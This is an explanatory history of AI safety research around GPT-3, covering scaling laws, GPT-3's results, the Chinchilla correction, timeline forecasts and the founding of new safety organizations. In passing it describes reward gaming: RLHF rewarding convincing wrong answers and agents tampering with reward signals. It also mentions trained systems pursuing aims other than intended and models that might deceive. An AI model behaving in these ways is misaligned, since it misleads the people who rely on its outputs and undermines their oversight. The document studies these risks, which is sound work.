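# GPT-3, Scaling Laws and the Founding of New AI Safety Organizations, 2020–2022

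## What did AI safety work look like before GPT-3?

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced in May 2020. It was more than a hundred times the size of OpenAI's 2019 model, and it came four months after an OpenAI paper showing that such models improve at a predictable rate as they grow. Within about a year, three groups that would become very important to research on the dangers of advanced AI had started work: Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research. Funding and staff for this research also grew. All this happened before ChatGPT made AI a public concern in November 2022.

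GPT-3 is only one possible explanation for the new safety organizations that followed it. The same period also brought a conflict inside OpenAI, slow progress at an older research institute, and large new fortunes in technology shares and cryptocurrency, any of which might have led to new organizations without GPT-3. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the field looked like in 2019, along with a few technical terms.

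### How a language model works

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters.

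Training begins with the parameters set to random values. The developer runs text through the model, and at each token the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty would give zero. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. This repeats over billions of tokens. The model learns the rules of grammar and facts such as the capital of France because they help with prediction, without anyone writing them in, and they are hard to read off from the parameters afterwards.

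Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the compute. "Scaling" means using more compute to train larger models on more text while leaving the method mostly unchanged.

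### What safety researchers were trying to do

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Training a model to predict text does not guarantee this. A model trained on internet text may answer a medical question with whatever usually follows such questions online, including bad advice. Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI until early 2021, used the word more narrowly than most, calling a system aligned if it is *trying* to do what its operator wants. An assistant who buys you apples because they believe you like them is aligned, even if you wanted oranges. Under this definition, ignorance and clumsiness are separate problems, less urgent than a capable system with the wrong aim.

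Technical AI safety is the wider term for research on methods for making AI systems safe, as distinct from policy, strategy or advocacy. Here it mainly means work on the risks of AI much more capable than today's, including the risk that people lose control of it altogether.

One method from this period, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was already practical. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs from a model and say which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. They then adjust the first model by trial and error until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version for simulated robots and video games in 2017, and OpenAI tried it on GPT-2 in 2019. It was clear early on that RLHF trains for what people rate highly,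 so when a task is too long or difficult for a person to check, a convincing wrong answer can score as well as a right one.

### The institutions in 2019

The oldest organization in the field was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded it under another name in 2000, originally to build a friendly AI themselves. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, work in those years had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, and got much of its money from the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. The subject became more respectable after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and OpenAI's founding in 2015 also helped.

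The AI safety field remained tiny. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, which made it the largest technical safety group in the world. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them recent arrivals. OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5.

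Three years later, MIRI (2019) told its donors that it was approaching 20 research staff and spending about $6 million a year. OpenAI and DeepMind had proper safety teams, though these were still small and sat inside much larger companies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. CHAI studied how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, so that nobody would need to write it down as an explicit goal. In one of its experiments, agents cooked with a partner in a simulated kitchen. An agent trained with a model of human play cooperated better with people than one trained only with copies of itself, because the latter had never trained with a partner that made human mistakes.

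That experiment is fairly typical of the time. Much of the safety work at CHAI and DeepMind concerned reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, usually in a game or on a small simulated grid. DeepMind's researchers asked, for example, when such an agent would have an incentive to tamper with the reward signal instead of doing the task. It was reasonable to guess that AI was heading in this direction, since the most impressive systems of the decade played Go and StarCraft. Language models figured less in the field's plans, although OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2 for some months, for fear of misuse, had started an argument about when laboratories should publish.

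Researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford wrote about broader questions of AI strategy and governance as well as alignment. FHI said it brought philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together and tried to protect them from ordinary academic pressures. Ought, a small San Francisco non-profit that began in 2018, tested whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into pieces simple enough to check.

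One person could still keep up with most of this. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, covered the public alignment work of 2019 and some of 2018 in about 8,300 words in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. He concentrated on articles with some conceptual insight and barely touched interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. The same people also held posts at several organizations. Introducing Christiano on a research podcast, Filan (2021) listed past and present posts at OpenAI, where Christiano eventually ran the language model alignment team, at FHI, and at his new Alignment Research Center. Christiano also had roles at Ought and at the field's main funder. The community was so small that a few people changing their minds or their jobs could look like a broader shift in the field.

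The money also came from few sources, most of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, started in 2019, distributed money that came mostly from Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. The Long-Term Future Fund, started in 2017, pooled smaller donations and often gave to individuals and young projects.

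One funder could cover a large share of an AI safety organization's budget. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,652,500 over two years for MIRI, on top of a three-year grant from October 2017. Spread evenly over their terms, the two grants come to about $2.6 million a year, more than two fifths of what MIRI spent in 2019.

### Would scaling be enough?

AI safety researchers disagreed about how powerful AI would arrive, and this shaped which projects they chose. Some thought the methods of 2019 might be enough with more compute and more data, while others thought those methods might stall until someone discovered new principles.

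Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for scale in a short essay of March 2019. He argued that over seventy years, general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten systems built on researchers' own understanding, in chess, Go, speech and vision. His examples are good, though there were also fields where human knowledge still helped. Critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that neural networks needed enormous numbers of examples where a child needs a few, failed on cases unlike their training data, and did not separate cause from correlation. Neither side could settle the matter in 2019. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs that lost track of their subject after a page, which could be interpreted as a limit of neural networks or as an early stage in their development.

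Christiano had found a way to act without waiting for the answer. In 2016 he described "prosaic AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes powerful AI will be built with methods much like today's machine learning.

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at "reasonable", more than 10 percent, and argued that this was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that researchers could start at once because they already knew roughly what the system would look like. Their work would probably carry over even if AI did need a new idea, because the new system would reuse many of the old techniques. If AI came soon, it would most likely be prosaic, and few people would be working on the problem.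 He guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as it was if AI came later. This case for prosaic alignment predates GPT-3 by about three and a half years and did not depend on scaling being the likely route to AGI, though a striking result from scaling could raise the estimated chance.

MIRI sought new ideas because it worried about what kind of AGI the existing ones might produce, not because it thought they would fail to produce one. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives the example of evolution, which produced human intelligence by blind trial and selection, without any theory to guide it. Gradient descent might do the same. But although evolution selected people for having descendants, people invented birth control. A machine produced by a similar process could also have aims quite different from those its makers selected for,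 and its workings would be "too opaque to align in practice".

People therefore disagreed about whether scaling known methods would produce powerful AI, and whether anyone could align a system made that way. Christiano thought scaling could produce powerful AI and considered its alignment an open question. MIRI agreed that scaling could work but was pessimistic about aligning the result. Marcus and other critics doubted that scaling would produce powerful AI. GPT-3 could provide direct evidence only about scaling, so a reader at MIRI who found it impressive had reason to be more alarmed but no reason to switch to prosaic alignment work.

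These views led to very different work. Someone who expected scaling to hit a wall thought there was time, and saw little reason to study systems that would soon be obsolete. Someone who expected scaling to work, and hoped that alignment would too, wanted to experiment on the biggest models available. Those were expensive to train and belonged to a handful of companies, so researchers with this view had reason to join a large laboratory or raise the money for one. MIRI's staff, who held a different combination of views, looked for a theory first, much as one would want Newtonian mechanics before aiming a rocket at the Moon. They also looked for new foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and did not expect the results to classify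 images any time soon.

MIRI also kept most of its work private. From late 2018 its policy was not to publish new results unless there was a specific reason to, so outsiders had only MIRI's own account of its progress. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2019, its director, Nate Soares, reported that progress was steady but slower than expected, and that he was disappointed at how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions. The appeal also named Buck Shlegeris as the contact for MIRI's recruiting workshops for computer scientists. He later helped lead Redwood Research, which worked on trained neural networks.

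Nor did the line between the camps run neatly between institutions. On 29 May 2020, a day after OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper, a research fellow at MIRI published a long comparison of safety proposals for current machine learning. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, put each of them to four tests:

- *Outer alignment*: if a system really did pursue the objective used in training, would that be good?
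- *Inner alignment*: does the trained system pursue that objective, or something that merely went along with it during training?
- *Training competitiveness*: could a developer train such a system without falling behind less careful rivals?
- *Performance competitiveness*: would the finished system be able to do what people want from advanced AI?

The proposals included debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with help from copies of an AI system, and the next system learns to imitate the result. Both are meant to address the weakness of RLHF on questions too hard for an unaided person to judge. Hubinger must have written nearly all of this before GPT-3 was public, so it is a fair sample of prosaic alignment just before the model's release. Researchers had fairly detailed plans but few systems capable enough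 to try them on.

### Chronology, January 2020 to November 2022

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws for language models |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| June 2020 | OpenAI begins giving selected outside users access to GPT-3 |
| December 2020 | OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, is leaving; several colleagues leave around the same time |
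| April 2021 | Paul Christiano announces the Alignment Research Center |
| May 2021 | Anthropic, founded by Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff, announces its first $124 million of investment |
| During 2021 | Redwood Research, which appears to have started in 2019, grows into a full research group |
| January 2022 | OpenAI publishes InstructGPT, versions of GPT-3 that it trained with RLHF |
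| February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, opens |
| April 2022 | Anthropic announces a further $580 million, in a round led by FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Early November 2022 | FTX collapses, and the Future Fund with it |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

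## What did the scaling laws and GPT-3 show?

Before 2020, both sides of the argument over scaling had relied mostly on examples. That year, OpenAI published two papers with measurements. The first, in January, gave formulas for how a language model's error falls as the model grows. The second, in May, introduced GPT-3, which was a demanding test of those formulas because it was more than a hundred times larger than any model used to derive them.

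### Three formulas for the loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest about the size of GPT-2. They trained each model on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They then measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on 1,024-token passages they had held back from training.

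A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this error from a model's size, the amount of training data or the compute used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues found one for each of the three, assuming in each case that the other two were not limiting the model's performance.

| Quantity | Fitted law for the loss, L | Range of the fit | Effect of a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
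|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup> | Six orders of magnitude | Loss × 0.84 | About 9,000 times |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup> | More than two orders of magnitude | Loss × 0.80 | About 1,500 times |
| Compute, C, in petaflop-days | L = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup> | Eight orders of magnitude | Loss × 0.89 | About a million times |

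A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the number a machine performs in a day at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. N excludes the parameters that only convert tokens into numbers, because the trend is much cleaner without them.

These are power laws, which means that multiplying the quantity by ten multiplies the loss by the same factor whatever the starting point. With an exponent of 0.076, ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.84. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 10 percent each time. At 15 billion parameters, the loss is 1.93, equivalent to about 14 percent, and at 150 billion it is 1.62, equivalent to about 20 percent.

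The improvement was slow for such large increases in size, but very regular. Each law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a laboratory can train a series of cheap models and extend the line to estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for it. Laboratories usually can't forecast the benefit of a promising new algorithm this way.

Many design choices mattered little. For example, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model with GPT-2's proportions. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which these models had not trained on, fell in parallel with loss on web text.

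Kaplan and colleagues also found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C<sup>0.73</sup> and the number of training tokens as C<sup>0.27</sup>. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model more than five times larger but give it less than twice as much text, and stop training well before the loss levels off. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", but their advice on how to divide compute between model size and data later needed correcting.

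"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that it had no theory to explain its laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. It also noted that the laws contradicted each other if extended far enough. Beyond roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of compute and a trillion parameters, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for the amount of text in use. At least one law had to fail by then, though the estimate of that point could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

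### Why a falling loss does not say which abilities will appear

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and few tokens on an ordinary web page depend on arithmetic. A model could therefore go from failing at arithmetic to doing it well while its average loss hardly changed, and someone tracking only the loss would not notice the improvement.

Test scoring can also make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, will get the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. If its accuracy on each digit rises to 90 percent, its score rises to about 59 percent.

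Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point by analogy to economics, where smooth overall growth doesn't show which inventions produced it. Researchers could therefore use the laws to forecast that a larger model would predict text better, but not whether it could translate, write software or deceive someone. Those abilities mattered more to safety researchers, and the only way to find out whether a model had them was to build it and test it.

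### How OpenAI built GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues did this on a large scale. They credit Kaplan and McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI at the end of 2020, designed and led the research.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled better sources. It added pages linked from Reddit, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. Text that OpenAI considered better came up more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less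 than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Predicting a token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the total is about 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 3,640 petaflop-days. A machine doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about ten years. A model of GPT-2's size took tens of petaflop-days.

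The design was otherwise very close to GPT-2's, so most of the improvement must have come from the larger model and the larger, more varied training text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion found it remarkable that this was enough to produce new abilities. The loss also behaved roughly as the January paper had predicted, following the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only slight deviations, even though GPT-3 came within about a factor of three of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues thought the laws might break down.

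### Few-shot learning, step by step

The usual way to apply a language model to a task in 2020 was fine-tuning, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Every new task needed its own collection. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without any further training. In few-shot learning, a model does a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt, the text it receives as input:

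1. The tester picks some solved examples of the task, typically 10 to 100. They have to fit within 2,048 tokens, the most that GPT-3 can take in at once.
2. The tester writes the examples one after another as plain text and adds a new problem without its answer. For translation, the text might contain "dog = chien" and "house = maison" and end with "bread =".
3. GPT-3 calculates the probability of each possible next token, exactly as in training. Because the text so far pairs English words with French ones, "pain" is now a likely continuation.
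4. The tester takes GPT-3's continuation as its answer. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is usually the option to which GPT-3 gives the highest probability, after an adjustment for length.
5. The parameters do not change. GPT-3 keeps nothing from this problem, so the next one needs examples of its own.

Brown and colleagues also ran one-shot tests, which gave the model a single example, and zero-shot tests, which gave it only an instruction. GPT-2 had shown the same ability, but too weakly to be of much use.

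Larger models made better use of examples in the prompt. In a test where models supply the last word of a passage, examples raised GPT-3's score from 76 to 86 percent, well above the previous record of 68. The same examples lowered the score of the smallest model in the study from 43 to 22 percent.

It was less clear whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognizing tasks it had already learned in training. Brown and colleagues could not settle this and suspected that the answer varied by task. The ability to translate must come from training, because a few dozen examples are not enough to learn a language. But when asked to remove random punctuation from inside words, GPT-3 succeeded 8 percent of the time with no examples and 67 percent of the time with 100. That task is unlikely to be common on the internet, so GPT-3 probably learned something from the examples.

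### Results at eight sizes

OpenAI trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens as GPT-3, so comparing the models shows the effect of size. The average score on 42 tests rose steadily with size, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples. The table gives two results for all eight models.

| Parameters | Quiz questions right, few-shot (TriviaQA) | People's accuracy at telling generated news from real news |
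|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7% | 76% |
| 350 million | 16% | 61% |
| 760 million | 27% | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 42% | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 52% | 60% |
| 13 billion | 58% | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 71% | 52% |

TriviaQA is a set of general knowledge questions, which the models had to answer without looking anything up. It is the clearest case of steady improvement, with a gain at every step. GPT-3 also beat the best fine-tuned model that couldn't look anything up, which scored 60.5 percent, and a fine-tuned system that could search for relevant text, which scored 68 percent. But on Natural Questions, a similar test with more detailed questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9 percent, while the best fine-tuned model that couldn't search scored 36.6 percent.

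For the news test, the researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 real articles and had each model write articles of about 200 words to match. Around 80 Americans per model then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 52 percent of the time for GPT-3, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 86 percent of the time for a deliberately bad model. Accuracy generally fell as the models got larger, though the 760-million-parameter model was an exception. A smaller trial with articles of about 500 words also gave 52 percent for GPT-3. The judges were ordinary readers without access to a search engine, and an editor checking facts would probably have done better.

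Arithmetic improved much more suddenly. With examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time, and every other kind of problem less than 10 percent of the time. GPT-3 scored 100 percent on two-digit addition, 80 percent on three-digit addition and 94 percent on three-digit subtraction. It scored about 25 percent on four-digit addition and subtraction, 10 percent on the five-digit versions, and 29 percent on two-digit multiplication.

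Part of this jump may come from the gap in model sizes. GPT-3 is more than thirteen times as large as the next largest model, while each of the other models is less than three times as large as the one below it. A model between the two largest might have had intermediate scores. Memorization is a less likely explanation. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17, and many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one.

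Later that year, another OpenAI team investigated such jumps in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They asked models of the GPT-3 family for 6 times 4 and recorded the probability of each possible answer. The smallest models favoured small numbers near those in the question. Somewhat larger ones gave more weight to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. The loss on the right answer fell smoothly as the models grew, although marking only the final answers would have shown smaller models failing and larger ones succeeding.

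### What GPT-3 could not do

Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence in long passages. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. It did little better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, or whether one sentence implies another. On a hard version of the second task, the seven smaller models all scored about 33 percent, the same as guessing, while GPT-3 scored 40 percent.

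GPT-3 also reproduced prejudices from its training text. The researchers tested it on 388 occupations with phrases such as "The detective was a", and for 83 percent of them it was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one. It also used words such as "terrorism" more often when writing about Islam than about other religions.

The tests also had a problem, because a bug in OpenAI's filter had left some test material in the training text. Retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so the researchers scored it separately on questions that did not overlap with that text. Most results hardly changed, but the researchers marked two as doubtful. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-3 beat specially trained models on some tasks but not on others, including SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

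The researchers had broader doubts about the method. Training gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters, and a model that only sees text has no experience of the physical world. GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime, so it only partly resolved Marcus's complaint about how many examples neural networks need. It could pick up some tasks from a few examples, but only after all that training.

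Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, concluded that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" ("self-supervised" means learning from raw text without labels). They suggested remedies that included adding images and learning from people what a model should aim for, which is the idea behind RLHF. The second suggestion gave alignment researchers something practical to do, since they could now apply RLHF to a much more capable model.

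### Scaling beyond text

One possible objection was that these regularities were peculiar to language. In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues reported similar laws for images, video, pictures with captions, and mathematics problems. They added a constant to the formula:

L = L<sub>∞</sub> + (x<sub>0</sub> / x)<sup>α</sup>

Here x is the number of parameters, the compute or the amount of data, and α is the exponent. The constant L<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because the data are partly unpredictable. Models with a billion parameters had nearly reached this floor for images of 8 by 8 pixels. The researchers could not estimate the floor for language, even with the results from GPT-3.

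Henighan and colleagues took models that had learned to generate images and trained them further to recognize what a picture shows. Larger models kept getting better at this even when their loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. On math problems harder than those in training, however, a large model did no better than a small one with the same training loss, so size helped only by lowering that loss.

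### The Chinchilla correction

The advice to use most extra compute to make models larger was influential. Several of the largest language models of the next two years were trained, like GPT-3, on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data. All three methods showed that the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

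The earlier result was wrong partly because of the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. Developers lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, whatever length of training they wanted to study. The loss partway through a long run is higher than the loss from a run planned to stop at that point, so training on less text looked worse than it was. The error would have been greatest for small budgets, where it made the best models look too small, so the best size seemed to grow too fast as budgets rose. Kaplan and colleagues also worked mostly with much smaller models, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

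Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, an existing DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, Gopher 60.0 and GPT-3 43.9. Chinchilla also took less compute to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size. This was only one comparison at full scale, but the gap was large and appeared on nearly every test.

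By this standard, GPT-3 was much too large for the amount of data it was trained on. It was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

The correction changed how developers should divide compute between parameters and data, but it left the case for scaling intact. Hoffmann and colleagues still found that loss falls predictably as compute grows, and their formula again has one term that shrinks with more parameters and another that shrinks with more data. If anything, the case became stronger, since developers had been getting less from their compute than they could have. The new limit was the supply of text, because they estimated that training a trillion-parameter model optimally would take about 21 trillion tokens,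 some seventy times what GPT-3 had used. The correction came in March 2022, after Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research had all started work, so only the 2020 version of the laws could have influenced their founders.

Researchers today treat scaling laws as useful fits that hold over a limited range. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents Kaplan and colleagues' formulas as one of several empirical results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local model of the data, not a universal theorem, because the slope can change between experimental settings. A laboratory therefore has good reason to refit the curve on its own smaller models before forecasting how its next one will perform.

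## Who was convinced by the results, and who was not?

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post or a press campaign, and many of its first readers were unimpressed. Within days nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had liked GPT-2 enough to build a bot with it, argued in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that OpenAI had merely built a bigger GPT-2. The transformer, the type of neural network that both models use, had improved results so much that researchers had to write a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE. GPT-3 did only moderately well on SuperGLUE, so it looked like a much smaller advance.

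Opinions began to change once people could try the model. OpenAI gave selected users access in June, and on 18 July the programmer Simon Willison (2020) wrote that GPT-3 was producing "ridiculously cool demos", while recommending an article that warned against expecting too much. The benchmark scores in the paper gave little idea of what GPT-3 was like to use, since none measured whether it could write a parody or a working web page from a short description.

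### Two early converts

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, made the fullest case that GPT-3 mattered. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) defends the view that simple neural networks become more intelligent as developers train larger ones on more varied data, without further breakthroughs. It also gives an argument for why predicting text could lead that far. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together, and each step lowers its error a lot. Later gains are tiny. A model that writes "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things" has left out only the "s" in "she", and getting every such pronoun right would lower its average error by less than 0.02 bits per character.

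People predict English with an error of about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern estimated that the error of 2020's models was more than 0.4 bits higher. That gap must reflect most of what the models could not do, including following cause and effect and remembering which characters in a story are dead, because nobody can reliably predict passages that depend on those abilities without having them.

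Gwern had long found this argument logical but unconvincing, because nobody could tell from it how much text or compute a model would need, and the answer might be more than exists. Gwern had also suspected, from other large models, that the gains were already shrinking and that it would be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its loss was still falling as predicted. Gwern wrote of the people who had believed in scaling all along, "I have to admit, I was wrong and they were right". They included Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, so at least one of Anthropic's founders was already convinced before GPT-3.

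In July, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, warned in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) that companies could already afford far more powerful systems and had not realized it. He put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings, so any of them could pay $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. Jones considered likely obstacles, such as the supply of chips and text, and thought none would stop companies for long. He expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects within months.

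On 26 October, Gwern noted that nobody had announced a comparable model larger than even Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which predated GPT-3 and had 17 billion parameters. Gwern thought the other laboratories did not believe in scaling. In Gwern's account, DeepMind expected to have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one at a time, and Google Brain preferred work that could soon improve a product. In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

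By the spring of 2021, Jones considered his post "shrill". He also wrote that he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even among people who seemed likely to. Jones soon joined Anthropic. His acquaintances are a small sample, but his remark is early evidence that GPT-3 did not lead many people to enter the field.

### What happened to the forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most influential forecast of the period. She posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) in September on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Cotra's level was "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25. She explained her method to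 Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*:

1. The human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations per second. This is a central guess, and it could be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude.
2. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a brain, but engineers usually design things less efficiently than evolution does. On balance, Cotra assumed a model ten times larger than the brain estimate.
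3. Trends in how training compute grows with model size then give a total. Her central estimates ran from about 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> operations with the methods of 2020. Even the lowest is some 30 million times what GPT-3 took.
4. The forecast date is when a developer could afford that much compute, given falling prices, better methods and larger budgets.

The estimates of training compute covered about 22 orders of magnitude when more extreme assumptions were included. *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the report and its critics, gives the resulting forecast as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

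GPT-3 probably had little effect on these numbers. Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, and her calculation starts from the human brain, so the result would have been much the same if GPT-3 had been less impressive. The conclusion was not new to her employer, Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and Cotra told Filan that the organization was already acting on that assumption. Her report gave the assumption a better justification. She said that if AI might arrive that soon, a funder could guess which companies would build it and with what kind of model, and could support much more specific research.

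Her own views changed more over the next two years. In 2020 she put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15 percent, with a median of around 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the chance by 2036 to 35 percent and moved the median to 2040. Her main reason was that she now counted less capable AI as transformative, since AI that could automate most AI research would speed up everything else. She had also come to think that training might need less compute than she had assumed, and models had improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters expected. GPT-3 came out before her first forecast, so its release cannot explain the change. Cotra also observed that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong over those two years.

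On 18 January 2020, the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question to its members, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and tracked their forecasts over time. To qualify as weakly general, a single system had to pass several tests, including the mathematics section of a US college admissions exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The early and late figures below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the others come from a discussion among forecasters in April 2022, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022).

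| When | Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| April 2022 | 2036 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 |

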